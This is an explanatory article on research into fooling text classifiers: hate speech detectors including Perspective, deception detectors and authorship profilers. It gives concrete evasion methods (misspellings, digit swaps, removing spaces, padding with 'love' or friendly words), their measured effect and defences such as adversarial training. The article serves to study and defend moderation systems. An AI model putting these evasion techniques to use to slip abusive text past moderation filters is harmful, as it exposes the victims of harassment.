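# N. Asokan and colleagues on fooling text classifiers: hate speech, deception and writing style

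## The researchers, their project and how text classifiers work

A text classifier is a program that assigns a piece of writing to a class, such as spam or ordinary mail, after training on examples that people have labelled. Social media companies use text classifiers to screen comments for hate speech. Researchers have also tried them on harder tasks, such as telling lies from honest statements and working out who wrote an anonymous text. Between 2018 and 2020, the security researcher N. Asokan and the language researcher Tommi Gröndahl published three studies of these uses, one of them with three other coauthors. They examined what the classifiers respond to and how a writer might evade them.

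### The researchers and their project

Asokan works on systems security, the design of computer systems that withstand attack. By his own account, he spent seventeen years in industrial research, at IBM's Zurich laboratory and then at Nokia. He co-founded the Secure Systems Group at Aalto University in Finland and co-led it until 2019, when he moved to the University of Waterloo in Canada. Little of his best-known work concerns language. When the University of Waterloo (2026) gave him its rare title of University Professor, it credited him with helping to design the pairing protocol that every Bluetooth device uses, and listed the security of AI systems among his more recent interests.

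Gröndahl, the first author of all three papers, was a cognitive scientist at the University of Helsinki whose earlier studies had focused on language. According to Aalto University's *Technology that's better at detecting hate speech may also increase security risks*, he joined Asokan's group after a summer internship in which he helped run user studies, and he had no background in security when he started. The other three coauthors of the 2018 paper were Luca Pajola, then a master's student at the University of Padua; Mauro Conti, Pajola's supervisor there; and Mika Juuti, a doctoral candidate at Aalto who worked on machine learning in information security.

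The papers belong to an Aalto University project whose page, *Deception Detection via Text Analysis*, describes methods for "both offense and defense". The group would attack existing detectors to find their weak points, then try to make the detectors more resistant. An earlier summary from the university emphasized hate speech and trolling, though it already described text analysis as both a security tool and a privacy breach. As part of the project, the group also generated fake restaurant reviews to see whether automatic detection could catch them, and added synthetic examples to small collections of toxic text.

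Gröndahl, Pajola and colleagues presented *All You Need is "Love"* (2018), a set of experiments on hate speech detectors, at AISec, an AI and security workshop held in Toronto in October 2018. *Text Analysis in Adversarial Settings* (2019), Gröndahl and Asokan's survey in the journal *ACM Computing Surveys*, covers what writing style reveals about lying and authorship. Their *Effective writing style transfer via combinatorial paraphrasing* (2020), from the 2020 Privacy Enhancing Technologies Symposium (PETS), describes ParChoice, a tool that disguises an author's style by paraphrasing.

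### From sentences to numbers

A classifier needs numbers as input, so someone has to decide how to convert text into them. Pajola (2018) describes the usual steps in his master's thesis, *Hate Speech Detection*. The developer collects documents and splits each one into units, often also removing very common words such as "the" and shortening words such as "books" to "book". Each document then becomes a row in a large table, with one column for every feature the model uses. Each entry records either whether the feature occurs in the document or how often it occurs.

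A table of single words doesn't record their order. A simple way to keep some of that order is to use n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive words or characters. The detectors in the 2018 study convert text to lower case and remove punctuation, so "She grows strawberries." becomes "she grows strawberries". A word-based model that uses runs of one to three words gets six features from this sentence: "she", "grows", "strawberries", "she grows", "grows strawberries" and "she grows strawberries". A character-based model that uses runs of three characters, including spaces, gets twenty features, starting with "she", "he " and "e g" and ending with "ies".

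Now suppose that the writer swaps two letters and types "strabwerries". Any reader will cope. The features do less well, and how much less depends on the kind of model:

| Features | Before the typo | Still there afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Runs of one to three words | 6 | 3 |
| Runs of three characters | 20 | 16 |
| Runs of one to five characters, counting repeats | 100 | 82 |

The misspelling removes the word "strawberries" and every longer run that contained it. It removes only four of the three-character runs, "raw", "awb", "wbe" and "ber", while others such as "str", "tra", "err" and "ies" remain as clues to the original word. Gröndahl and colleagues therefore predicted, before running their experiments, that character-based models would handle misspellings better, because many of their n-grams survive.

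A word-based model that just counts n-grams has no column for a misspelt word such as "strabwerries", so it ignores the word. Neural networks that process a sentence word by word usually replace it with a placeholder, the "unknown word" token. Every unfamiliar word gets the same token, whether it is a mistyped insult, a rare surname or the Latin name of a plant. A University of Washington lecture illustrates this loss of information with a sentence about the Milky Way in which the token has replaced "Milky". A person can guess the missing word from the one next to it, but not from the token itself.

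Current language models mostly avoid the problem by working with subwords, fragments that a procedure builds by repeatedly merging adjacent pieces of text that often occur together. A misspelt word is split into unusual fragments, which preserve some of its spelling. The word-based detectors in the 2018 study could not split words this way.

### Training, testing and scoring

Training gives the features their influence. In logistic regression, one of the simplest methods and one that the 2018 study includes, each feature x has a weight b, and the model adds up the weighted features:

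z = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + bₙxₙ

It then converts the sum into a probability between 0 and 1:

p = eᶻ / (1 + eᶻ)

A sum of 0 gives a probability of 0.5, and a sum of 2 gives about 0.88. Training adjusts the weights until the probabilities match the labels on the training examples as closely as possible. In a hate speech detector, words that appear mostly in hateful examples get positive weights, and those found mostly in ordinary examples get negative ones. The result depends only on the total, so anything that lowers the total makes the text look less hateful, whatever else it contains. Neural networks stack many such sums in layers, so combinations of features can affect the result as well as single features.

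A model overfits when it fits its training examples very well but does badly on others. According to course slides from UMass Amherst, the standard way to diagnose overfitting is to compare the model's results on the training examples with its results on a separate test set not used in training.

The obvious score is accuracy, the share of correct answers, but it misleads when one class is rare. Suppose that a test set has 1,000 comments, 50 of them hateful. A classifier flags 40 comments, and 30 of those really are hateful. Its accuracy is 97%, which sounds excellent until one notices that a program which never flags anything would get 95%. *Text Classification* (2026), a set of course slides, recommends precision and recall for lopsided data like this. Precision is the share of flagged comments that deserve the flag, here 30/40 = 0.75. Recall is the share of hateful comments that the classifier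 catches, here 30/50 = 0.60. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of the two, and runs from 0 (worst) to 1 (best):

F1 = 2 × 0.75 × 0.60 / (0.75 + 0.60) ≈ 0.67

The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of its two inputs. A program that flagged all 1,000 comments would have perfect recall and a precision of 0.05. Its F1 score would be about 0.10, while an ordinary average would be 0.53.

The 0.67 in the 2018 results is the score for the hateful class alone. The same classifier scores about 0.98 on the ordinary class, and the plain average of the two, called the macro-averaged F1, is 0.83. Gröndahl and colleagues use the macro average to compare detectors and mostly use the hateful-class score to measure attacks, so the two sets of figures are not directly comparable.

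A good F1 score on a separate test set can still overstate how well a model will work on other text. Developers usually collect one body of text and split it, so the training and test sets share topics, slang and labellers. If most of the hateful comments in a collection came from quarrels about one television programme, the programme's name would predict the label equally well in both sets. The detector would score highly, then fail on a hateful comment about football. Pajola points out that machine learning methods generally assume that training and test data come from the same distribution. A test set from the same source as the training data cannot show how the model performs when that assumption is false.

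### Testing against an adversary

Ordinary test sets are also limited because the people who wrote the comments were not trying to beat the detector being tested. Gröndahl and colleagues describe earlier hate speech research as considering only "naive adversaries", who make no attempt to avoid detection. Security researchers instead assume that an adversary will try to defeat the system. They specify what the adversary wants, knows and can change, and then test the system against that adversary. An average over typical inputs is of little use to them, because an adversary will look for unusual ones.

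Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a reference work from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, distinguish three levels of attacker knowledge. A white-box attacker knows everything about the system, including its training data and architecture. A black-box attacker knows little or nothing about the system, and may only be able to submit inputs and see the outputs. Grey-box attackers fall somewhere between. White-box tests show the worst case, while black-box tests are closer to what an outsider can do.

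The adversary in the 2018 study controls the text completely but cannot see the model's parameters. The adversary wants a hateful message to pass as ordinary while keeping its meaning. For one of the six basic attacks, the adversary also knows, or correctly guesses, which words are common in the non-hateful part of the training data.

All six are evasion attacks, in which someone changes an input so that a trained classifier misjudges it but a human reader still understands it. The classifier itself does not change, unlike in a poisoning attack, which corrupts the training. Vassilev and colleagues trace early examples to 1988, and to work on spam filters in 2004. Much of the later research concerns images, where an attacker can change thousands of pixels by amounts too small to see. In text, every changed letter is visible, so an attack is usually required to preserve the meaning instead.

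Attackers can evade classifiers with simple methods. Vassilev and colleagues cite a study of a commercial detector of phishing pages, fake websites that steal passwords. Among 4,600 samples that the detector had marked as uncertain, the researchers found 100 adversarial examples. The attackers had used techniques such as cropping, masking and blurring images.

The most direct defence is adversarial training, in which the defender applies the attack to the training examples, keeps the correct labels, and retrains the classifier with the altered examples included. Gröndahl and colleagues doubled the size of their training set by adding altered copies of the training texts from every class. According to Vassilev and colleagues, adversarial training usually lowers accuracy on unaltered data, and generating the examples takes a lot of computation. They also warn that researchers have a history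 of testing defences against weak attackers, and that stronger attackers then break them. One team they cite got past 13 published defences by designing an attack for each.

So far the adversary has been the person who writes the text, but in stylometry it can be the person who uses the classifier. Stylometry is the practice of inferring who wrote a text, or the writer's age or gender, from writing style. In their survey, Gröndahl and Asokan date it back at least to the 19th century and its computational form to the 1960s. Scholars mostly used it on literary works, but more recent research has turned to blogs, e-mails, forum posts and tweets. A stylometric classifier is called an author profiler, and using one to identify somebody who wishes to stay anonymous is a deanonymization attack. The people at risk, including whistle-blowers and dissidents, would fool the classifier to protect themselves.

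The same skill can help an abuser escape moderation or a dissident escape the police. Gröndahl said in Aalto University's account of his doctoral work that better classifiers also make both moderation and censorship easier, because "the techniques are the same".

In the ParChoice paper, Gröndahl and Asokan treat the profiler's owner as the adversary and the text's writer as the defender. They consider two kinds of adversary. The weak one has no access to the writer's disguising tool and trusts the profiler's output. The strong one knows which tool the writer used and can run it on other texts, and so can use adversarial training against the disguise.

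To steer a disguise towards or away from a particular style, the author needs some idea of how the adversary's profiler will classify the result, so she trains a stand-in, called a surrogate profiler. In the best case, the surrogate is the adversary's actual profiler. In the intermediate cases, it shares either the training data or the architecture with it. In the worst case, which Gröndahl and Asokan regard as the most realistic, it shares neither.

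## The 2018 experiments on hate speech detectors

Gröndahl and colleagues rebuilt seven hate speech detectors from four earlier papers. The detectors did badly both on data that other researchers had collected and on hateful text that Gröndahl's team had edited to evade detection.

### The detectors and their data

The study used four collections of labelled text, one of them in two versions. The largest consists of Wikipedia comments, each labelled by ten people. The rest are tweets. Davidson and colleagues labelled the tweets in one collection as hateful, offensive or neither. They argue in *Automated Hate Speech Detection and the Problem of Offensive Language* (2017) that people often use highly offensive terms in ways that are not hate speech. Another team later merged the last two labels, so that a classifier only had to separate hateful tweets from the rest.

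| Collection | Hateful | Other | Detectors rebuilt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia comments | 13,590 personal attacks | 102,274 | Logistic regression, multilayer perceptron |
| Davidson tweets, three labels | 1,430 | 19,190 offensive, 4,163 neither | Logistic regression |
| Davidson tweets, two labels | 1,430 | 23,353 | CNN+GRU |
| Racism and sexism tweets | 5,013 | 10,796 | CNN+GRU, LSTM |
| Tweets about refugees and Muslims | 414 | 2,021 | CNN+GRU |

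The two Wikipedia detectors are character-based and the other five are word-based. A multilayer perceptron is a simple neural network. An LSTM is a neural network that processes a sentence word by word, carrying information forward. The CNN+GRU combines a network similar to an LSTM with a layer that picks out short patterns of words.

These differences in design had little effect on performance. The researchers trained the four two-class designs on each collection, and the best and worst never differed by more than 0.07 in macro-averaged F1. On the Wikipedia comments, the scores ran from 0.85 to 0.87. Pajola found that the two Wikipedia detectors gave the same answer for 98.85% of the test comments, although one is a single weighted sum and the other a neural network. The team also fine-tuned a language model pretrained on Wikipedia articles. It scored 0.04 to 0.09 below the earlier detectors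 on three Twitter collections.

### Unfamiliar data and rude words

Detectors did much worse on collections they weren't trained on, where none scored above 0.51. Character-based logistic regression trained on Wikipedia data scored 0.86 on that collection and between 0.24 and 0.50 on the tweets.

Pajola's baseline, a program that labels everything as ordinary, gets a macro-averaged F1 of between 0.40 and 0.49 on these collections. About two thirds of the transferred scores are lower. The lowest, 0.11 to 0.23, came from detectors trained on tweets and tested on Wikipedia comments. Scores that low are possible only if the detectors flagged most of the ordinary comments, so a moderator would have had to check most of the site.

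Gröndahl and colleagues call poor transfer between datasets "the biggest issue of this topic so far". Differences in vocabulary are one likely cause. Pajola found that the datasets share their common words but differ in the rarer ones. Many of the LSTM's puzzling errors involved tweets about television shows, which mean little without context. The datasets also use different labels. A sexist remark need not be a personal attack, so a detector that correctly applies the labels it was trained on can still be wrong under the test set's labels. The experiment cannot separate these causes.

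They also ran five of the detectors on Davidson's offensive but non-hateful tweets. Four of them correctly labelled only 23% to 40% of these tweets as non-hateful. The CNN+GRU trained on tweets about refugees and Muslims got 89% right, but on average more than 40% of the words in each tweet were missing from its vocabulary, and it happened to treat the placeholder for unknown words as a sign of ordinary speech. A detector with a larger vocabulary might well have done worse.

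Perspective, a free service from Google's Jigsaw unit, had similar trouble. It scores a comment's "toxicity" from 0 to 1. Adding a curse word raised the score of "You are great" from 0.03 to 0.82 and of "I am so tired" from 0.06 to 0.85. Perspective's definition of toxicity covers rude comments as well as hateful ones, so a high score for swearing isn't necessarily a mistake. But the comment must also be likely to drive people out of a discussion, which a compliment is unlikely to do. In a separate test by MIT Technology Review, "Rape is a horrible crime" scored 81 percent and "race war now" only 24 percent.

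### Three kinds of edit

For the attacks, the researchers edited only the hateful test comments. They changed spelling, changed the boundaries between words, or added harmless words at the end, and tried two versions of each edit. The table gives F1 scores for the hateful class. Without edits, the character-based logistic regression scored 0.75 and the word-based LSTM 0.70. "Retrained" scores are those after adversarial training against the same edit.

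| Edit | Character model, attacked | Character model, retrained | LSTM, attacked | LSTM, retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misspellings | 0.60 | 0.71 | 0.40 | 0.66 |
| Digits for letters | 0.61 | 0.74 | 0.19 | 0.71 |
| Spaces added | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.42 | 0.64 |
| Spaces removed | 0.54 | 0.75 | 0.00 | 0.02 |
| Common English words added | 0.48 | 0.68 | 0.27 | 0.68 |
| Words from ordinary comments added | 0.47 | 0.67 | 0.15 | 0.69 |

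The spelling results match the prediction that character-based models would cope better. Retraining restored most of the lost performance in both kinds of model. It worked especially well against digit substitutions, because the same letter always becomes the same digit, so the altered words recur in the new training data. A defender could also convert the digits back. Random misspellings take many more forms. A spell checker brought the LSTM back to 0.67, but the CNN+GRU trained on the smallest Twitter collection, which originally scored 0.69, recovered only to 0.43.

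Removing the spaces turns a whole comment into one unknown word for a word-based model, so the result depends entirely on how the model treats unknown words. Adversarial training barely helps here, because it adds each run-together comment to the vocabulary as a single new word, which is useful only if somebody posts exactly the same comment again.

When word boundaries change, a character-based model loses only the n-grams that mark where words begin and end. It can also be defended by deleting the spaces from all text, in both training and use, so that these changes have no effect. Deleting the spaces lowered the two character-based models' F1 by at most 0.03. A later survey, *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses for Social Network Text Processing Applications* (2021), lists adversarial training and this sort of pre-processing as defences for hate speech detectors.

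Adding words leaves the original message intact and hurts character-based and word-based models about equally. Spammers had used the same trick for years, padding junk mail with words typical of legitimate messages until the filter let it through. Researchers call these "good word" attacks. Gröndahl and colleagues remark that hate speech researchers had neglected the parallel with spam.

### The "love" attack

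The attack in the paper's title combines two of these edits, removing the spaces and adding the word "love". It reduced the scores of all five word-based detectors to 0.00 or 0.01, and those of the two character-based detectors from 0.75 to 0.52 and 0.55.

Adding "love" contributed very little to this effect. Removing the spaces had already lowered the scores of the word-based detectors to 0.00 or 0.01, and those of the character-based ones to 0.54 and 0.56. The researchers included the word in case some models treated unknown words as a sign of hate. A strongly friendly word should then tip the result the other way.

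In 2017, *Deceiving Google's Perspective API Built for Detecting Toxic Comments*, by Hosseini, Kannan and colleagues, showed that small manual edits could cut the toxicity scores of abusive sentences to 0.20 or less. When Gröndahl's team repeated those edits on nine of the sentences, the scores were between 0.38 and 0.94, so Google had evidently updated the system. Aalto University's *Hate speech-detecting AIs are fools for 'love'* describes Perspective as having become resilient to simple typos. The "love" attack still lowered the scores of all nine sentences, from at least 0.88 to at most 0.37. Perspective rated comments scoring below 0.40 as unlikely to be toxic.

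Pajola's thesis also gives Perspective's scores for the same sentences with only the spaces removed. They range from 0.39 to 0.56, and six of the nine are exactly 0.51, which suggests that Perspective gave a default score to text it could not split into known words. Adding "love" then moved the score from the middle of the scale to the safe side. Nine sentences provide little evidence of how often the attack would have worked on real comments.

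In the August 2018 preprint, four of the rebuilt word-based detectors have different unattacked scores in different tables. For example, the CNN+GRU trained on tweets about refugees and Muslims scores 0.69 in one table and 0.78 in another. The detectors' collapse under attack is just as complete with either set of starting scores. The preprint also labels the "love" results as macro averages, whereas Pajola reports the same attacked scores as F1 for the hateful class. Pajola's label is more plausible, because a macro average of 0.00 would require a detector to misclassify every ordinary comment as well as every hateful one.

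Asokan, quoted in Boing Boing (2018), said of the attacks that the messages can be clear to any human, "especially the intended victim", but "AI models have trouble recognizing them". The article also raises the concern that a filter may mostly catch the wrong people, because dedicated harassers will keep probing it until something gets through, while people who discuss the harassment they have suffered will not. The study didn't test this, but its results on rude and hateful language make the concern reasonable.

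### Prevalence and presence

Gröndahl and colleagues write that adding words works because classification systems "make their decision based on prevalence instead of presence". A classifier takes the whole text into account, so pleasant material can keep it from detecting a hateful sentence, even though the sentence remains hateful.

For example, suppose a logistic regression detector has an intercept b₀ = −1, a weight of 4 for a certain hateful word, and a weight of −0.6 for each word of friendly small talk.

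Hateful word alone: z = −1 + 4 = 3, so p ≈ 0.95

With six words of small talk: z = −1 + 4 − (6 × 0.6) = −0.6, so p ≈ 0.35

If the detector flags anything above 0.5, the padded message gets through. A rule that uses only the highest weight in the message instead of the sum, and flags anything above 2, would still flag the padded message, because the highest weight is 4 with or without the small talk.

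The claim therefore holds for models that add up evidence for and against, but not for all classification systems. The highest-weight rule is also a classifier, since it sorts texts into two classes, and a sum without negative weights would resist padding as well. Pajola built one detector out of very shallow decision trees. Added words had no effect on it, but it was the least accurate version he tried. Deeper trees classified better but were easier to fool.

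Taking a maximum somewhere inside a model does not guarantee protection either. The CNN+GRU does this just before its last layer, but it takes the maximum over learned features, some of which may indicate ordinary speech. When common English words were added, the score of the version trained on racism and sexism tweets fell only from 0.76 to 0.64, while the score of the version trained on tweets about refugees and Muslims fell from 0.69 to 0.18. Both versions had the same design, so the difference must come largely from the data.

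The results of adversarial training also suggest that the weakness comes from the training data. Adding words from ordinary comments lowered the LSTM's score to 0.15, and retraining brought it back to 0.69, almost its original score, even though the model was still a classifier that combined evidence from the whole text. When small talk appears in both hateful and ordinary training examples, it no longer predicts the label, so its weight should shrink. If the small talk in the example above has weights near 0, the sum stays close to 3 however long the message gets.

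On the two-label Davidson tweets, retraining raised the CNN+GRU's score from 0.01 to only 0.27, still below the original 0.43. Added words had barely affected the three-label detector, but retraining lowered its score from 0.45 to 0.30. The researchers attribute these results to the small number of hateful examples in those collections. The test was also fairly easy, because they drew the added words from the same source in attack and defence, while a real attacker could look for words that still carry a negative weight.

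The researchers also suggest reconsidering keyword detection, which responds to the presence of a hateful word and ignores everything else. It would resist padding, but it would miss misspelt slurs, and it would flag the compliment in the "You are great" test every time if that test's curse word were on its list. The paper separately recommends ignoring single curse words. That would help with rudeness, but the list would then need words that are hateful in every context, and there are few of those. Pajola gave Perspective a sentence about an unnamed man who wants to kill all Jews, and then the same sentence about Hitler, which he regarded as a statement of historical fact. The scores were 0.95 and 0.92, so a detector can find the hateful words in both sentences without identifying which one is hate speech.

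### Later tests and the end of Perspective

The group tested part of its own advice two years later. In *A little goes a long way*, Juuti, Gröndahl and colleagues (2020) trained classifiers on 25 threatening comments and 7,955 others. BERT, a pre-trained language model, flagged no threats, which gave it a macro-averaged F1 of 0.50. The researchers then added 19 copies of each threat, inserting a random harmless sentence into each copy, and BERT's score rose to 0.71.

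However, plain copies with nothing inserted brought BERT to 0.70, so nearly all of that gain came from repetition. The harmless sentences helped simpler models more. Character-based logistic regression reached 0.67 with them and 0.63 with plain copies, and a word-based neural network reached 0.63 with them and 0.56 with plain copies. For word-based logistic regression, Juuti and colleagues liken the method to reducing the weights of words from the majority class, which is the repair described above. But they measured these gains on unedited comments, so the figures don't measure how well the method resists an attacker.

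Gröndahl's team kept its attack code private and offered it to genuine researchers on request. Wunderlin (2022), in *Adversarial Attacks in German Hate Speech Detection*, used the code to test Perspective and an academic system called HateMonitors on 2,550 German posts, 213 of them hateful. Removing the spaces and adding "Liebe" lowered Perspective's F1 on the hateful class from 0.344 to 0.128 and that of HateMonitors from 0.249 to 0. Both systems were weak even before the attack. HateMonitors scored 0.009 for the hate label alone, and reached 0.249 only because Wunderlin also counted posts that it had labelled offensive.

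When only the spaces were removed, Perspective gave more than 1,500 posts the same score, about 0.70, which was above Wunderlin's threshold for hate speech. Adding "Liebe", the German word for love, lowered most of these scores to about 0.07. As the 2018 paper had anticipated, the model treated unknown text as hateful, and a friendly word could reverse this. *HateBench* (2025), which tested detectors on hate speech written by language models, still found limited resistance to altered text.

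Jigsaw will run Perspective only until December 31, 2026, and will not help users move to a replacement, according to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. The company says that AI has advanced and that demand for a standalone tool has fallen. The closure affects more than comment sections. Jigsaw's engineering lead told Tech Brew (2023) that Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic had used Perspective to check their language models' output and to remove harmful training data. In *Bye Bye Perspective API*, Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) treat the closure as a lesson about the measuring tools researchers depend on.

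On the support forum of Discourse, a program for running online communities, users are recommending general language models as a replacement. These models work with subwords, so a comment without spaces no longer becomes a single unknown word. HateMonitors also used subwords but missed every hateful post in Wunderlin's "Liebe" test. However, it dates from 2019 and performed poorly even on unedited posts, so its failure is weak evidence about the much more capable models that forums are now adopting.

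## The 2019 survey of what writing style reveals about lying and authorship

In their 2019 survey, Gröndahl and Asokan questioned whether programs that detect lies work on unfamiliar data, where hate speech detectors do badly. They found no evidence that deception leaves a content-invariant stylistic trace, meaning a mark in writing style that appears whatever the text is about. They were also unsure how reliably style identifies an author, but judged that it works well enough to endanger people who write anonymously.

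### What counts as deception

Gröndahl and Asokan define deception by what the writer believes and intends. A deceives B if, for some proposition P:

1. A believes that P is false, and
2. A attempts to make B believe that P is true.

Someone who repeats a falsehood in good faith is not deceiving anyone. But suppose Bob asks where Jim is, and Alice says she saw him in the cafeteria. If she also saw him leave, her answer is true but still deceptive, because she expects Bob to conclude that Jim is still there.

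Alice's deception is implicit, because Bob has to infer the false proposition. In explicit deception, the writer states the false proposition. A fake hotel review can be either. A reviewer who claims to have stayed at a hotel he has never visited deceives explicitly. If he writes only that the hotel is excellent, he deceives implicitly, because readers will assume that he has visited it, even if he believes that the hotel is excellent.

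Trolls can also mean what they write and hide only their motive. A general lie detector would need cues that hold for all these cases. It would also have to do better than human readers, who without special training spot written lies about as well as chance, or worse.

### Four hypotheses and the evidence against them

Gröndahl and Asokan collected the features that at least three earlier studies had linked to deception, and drew four hypotheses from them: deceptive text is emotional, sounds certain, lacks detail and avoids the first person. The first two make sense if the writer is trying hard to persuade, and the last two if the writer has no first-hand experience to describe. But persuasion and lack of experience can have opposite effects on the text. Someone who never visited a hotel has little to say about "my room", but has a reason to write about it anyway, because a personal story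 is more convincing than a general one.

Studies disagree on whether deceptive text contains more or fewer first-person pronouns. Newman and colleagues (2003) collected true and false statements about abortion, friendship and a mock crime, and found fewer first-person pronouns in the lies. Ott and colleagues (2011) trained a classifier that separated fake from truthful hotel reviews with 89.8% accuracy, and the first person singular was among the strongest signs of a fake. The survey lists five studies that found more first-person pronouns in deceptive text and four that found fewer. One of those four, on e-mails from the collapsed energy company Enron, relied on earlier research to treat low pronoun use as a sign of deception and had no independent record of which e-mails were deceptive. Gröndahl and Asokan still made low use their default hypothesis, because they would expect people writing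 without first-hand experience to use fewer first-person pronouns.

Other features changed direction in the same way:

| Feature | More common in deceptive text | Less common in deceptive text |
|---|---|---|
| First-person pronouns | Fake hotel reviews | Opinions on abortion and friendship, dating profiles |
| Negative emotion words | Fake reviews attacking a hotel | Fake reviews praising a hotel, dating profiles |
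| Concrete detail | Fake reviews by experts | Fake reviews by crowdworkers |
| Words about causes | A question-and-answer game | Conversations with motivated liars |

Emotion words reflect what the writer is promoting rather than any stress caused by lying. A person who wants to discredit a hotel uses negative words, and a person who wants a date avoids them. In a study of company conference calls, even people in similar jobs differed, with deceptive finance chiefs using more words of certainty and deceptive chief executives using more words of hesitation. Gröndahl and Asokan suggest that the classifier may have picked up the executives' personal styles.

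High accuracy on one collection doesn't prove that writing style reveals lying, either. Velutharambath, Sassenberg and Klinger note in *What if Deception Cannot be Detected?* (2025) that Ott's team took its truthful reviews from genuine sources and commissioned the deceptive ones separately. The two groups of writers therefore differed in more than honesty, and a classifier could use any of those differences to tell the reviews apart.

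Machine-written reviews pose a separate problem. Juuti, Asokan and colleagues (2018) adapted machine translation software to generate reviews for a given restaurant, type of food and rating. In their user study, the reviews escaped detection at a rate of 3.5 out of 4, compared with 0.8 out of 4 for an earlier generator. A classifier trained on words, grammatical patterns and readability nevertheless caught them with an F1 of 0.97. The classifier learned to distinguish that generator's output from the mostly genuine reviews it imitated, which is different from detecting lies in the sense of the four hypotheses. Gröndahl and Asokan consider detection unsolved when the defender does not know which generator the attacker used.

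### Testing the conclusion across kinds of deception

The survey compares studies with different writers, tasks and measurements. Gröndahl and Asokan did not train a classifier on one kind of deception and test it on another. The studies' contradictory findings rule out simple generalizations such as "liars avoid the word I", but a classifier that combined many weak cues might still work on unfamiliar kinds of lie.

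Zeng, Liu and Verma (2022) tested the survey's conclusion in a three-page paper, *Does Deception Leave a Content Independent Stylistic Trace?* They pointed out that if the survey was right, every new scam would require a new dataset and a new detector. They trained the language model BERT separately on product reviews, phishing e-mails, job advertisements, political statements and news articles, then tested each version on all five. Verma, Dershowitz and colleagues (2025) give the detailed results in *Domain-independent deception*.

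When BERT was tested on the same kind of text it was trained on, its F1 scores were above 0.98 for phishing, job scams and fake news, 0.71 for product reviews and 0.59 for political statements. It mostly performed poorly on other kinds of text. For example, the phishing detector correctly classified 52% of product reviews and 54% of political statements.

The detectors seemed to transfer best to job scams, where those trained on product reviews and on fake news both had F1 scores above 0.95, but both were less accurate than a program that called every advertisement honest. Such a program would be right 96% of the time, because 13,735 of the 14,343 job advertisements were honest, while the two detectors were right 92% and 93% of the time. The product review detector's result on the phishing collection is more convincing, because it classified 72% of the e-mails correctly, compared with 60%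 for calling every e-mail honest.

Zeng and colleagues also trained BERT on all five collections together, and it did nearly as well on each as the specialized versions had. That is useful in practice, but the model may have learned five separate sets of cues.

In a larger experiment, Verma and colleagues trained 100 models on each collection and compared their F1 scores on the other four with those of a coin flip. Of the 20 pairings, ten beat the coin and eight did worse. The coin is a weak opponent, however. If a share q of the texts is deceptive, the two simplest strategies score as follows:

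Flip a coin: F1 = q / (q + 0.5)

Call everything deceptive: F1 = 2q / (q + 1)

The second score is higher for any mixture of honest and deceptive texts. With an even split, the scores are 0.50 and 0.67. A model can therefore score higher than the coin without distinguishing deceptive from honest texts. In the 2022 experiment, the fake news detector had an F1 of 0.667 and an accuracy of 50.3% on product reviews. It would get almost exactly the same results by calling every review in an evenly split collection deceptive.

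Verma and colleagues also looked for shared cues and found 17 features that helped classification in all five collections, including the words "and", "in", "is", "of", "on" and "the". But a feature can help in every collection without indicating the same thing in each. First-person pronouns would also qualify as shared by this measure, even though they point towards deception in hotel reviews and away from it in dating profiles.

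The two groups also disagree about what deception is. Verma and colleagues do not require intention, which is hard to establish, and call an act deceptive if people would be less likely to comply once they knew the full story. The political statements they use have truth ratings from the fact-checking site PolitiFact. A politician who believes a false claim would not be deceiving anyone by Gröndahl and Asokan's definition. A detector could therefore do well on those statements by recognizing false claims, without detecting any intention to deceive.

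Velutharambath and colleagues based their 2025 deception test on what participants believed. In the later version of the experiment, each participant saw ten statements in five opposing pairs, such as that camels store fat in their humps and that they store water there. Participants chose the statement they believed most strongly, explained why, and then wrote one argument for it and one for its opposite. The honest and deceptive texts therefore had the same authors and subjects. The earlier and later versions together produced 2,803 texts in German and English.

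Velutharambath and colleagues found no significant correlation between deception and any of the usual cues in these texts. In four older English collections, they found significant but weak and inconsistent correlations. A measure of "authentic" language correlated with honesty in two collections of opinions, but with deception in one of everyday statements and one of personal plans.

Classifiers showed the same pattern. A fine-tuned model reached an F1 of about 0.8 on one of the older collections, even on topics absent from its training data, but every method did about as well as chance on the new texts. Language models given a simple instruction tended to call everything truthful. When told to reason first, the smaller ones instead called too many texts deceptive. Larger models, including GPT-4o, were not much better. GPT-4o is far weaker than the models of late 2026, so its failure is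 little evidence of what they could do.

This experiment is the best evidence so far for the survey's conclusion, and it also suggests why some earlier detectors worked. Both arguments in a pair were meant to persuade, and neither depended on first-hand experience. This removed the two differences that Gröndahl and Asokan say produce the usual cues, and the cues disappeared. The experiment doesn't show that all lies are undetectable, because the stakes were low and a fraudster inventing an alibi has to make up far more than the participants did.

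### Looking beyond the text

Gröndahl and Asokan recommend comparing the content of a text with that of other texts. Trolls may misrepresent a news story to support their own view, so one team measured how closely each comment matched the article it appeared under. This improved troll detection. Other researchers looked for reviews that repeat one another, since spammers often post the same message in many places. Their F1 scores ranged from 0.50 to 0.80, lower than the best results on hotel reviews, but these methods need no labelled examples of lies.

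Information about the account can also help. In a study of trolls on a news forum, this metadata was more useful than any feature of the language. Linguistic cues may still help within a single subject area, especially when combined with metadata.

None of these methods detects an intention to deceive, and Gröndahl and Asokan think that detecting it from text alone may be impossible in principle. The search for repeated messages depends on spammers reusing text. By the time of the survey, one team's machine-written restaurant reviews had got past a plagiarism detector, and language models now make it easy to write a new text for every fake review.

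### Identifying authors by style

Authorship research depends on what the survey calls the Human Stylome Hypothesis, the idea that each author has a unique writing style that stays largely the same across texts, even on different subjects. In 2013, for example, stylometric analysis pointed to J. K. Rowling as the likely author of a novel published under a pseudonym, and she later confirmed that she wrote it. But people also adapt their style to the occasion. When one team grouped 1,000 authors by style, it got only 16 clusters, with no clear separation between individuals.

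Writeprints is the best-known set of features for identifying authors. Its 270 features include the frequencies of letters, punctuation marks and function words such as "the" and "of", along with sentence and paragraph counts. Zheng and colleagues, who introduced it, identified the right author among 20 candidates with 97.69% accuracy, using between 30 and 92 articles by each candidate. But Writeprints also counts keywords specific to the subject matter, so an author who always writes about the same thing may be recognizable from the topic alone.

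Simple features often do best. In a comparison of 39 feature types, the top five were single words with punctuation and runs of one to four characters. Short runs of characters occur in every text and indirectly reflect many other features. For example, an author who often writes "which" will also have a high count of "whi". But these counts also depend on topic, so an author who often writes about whisky will have a high count of "whi" too.

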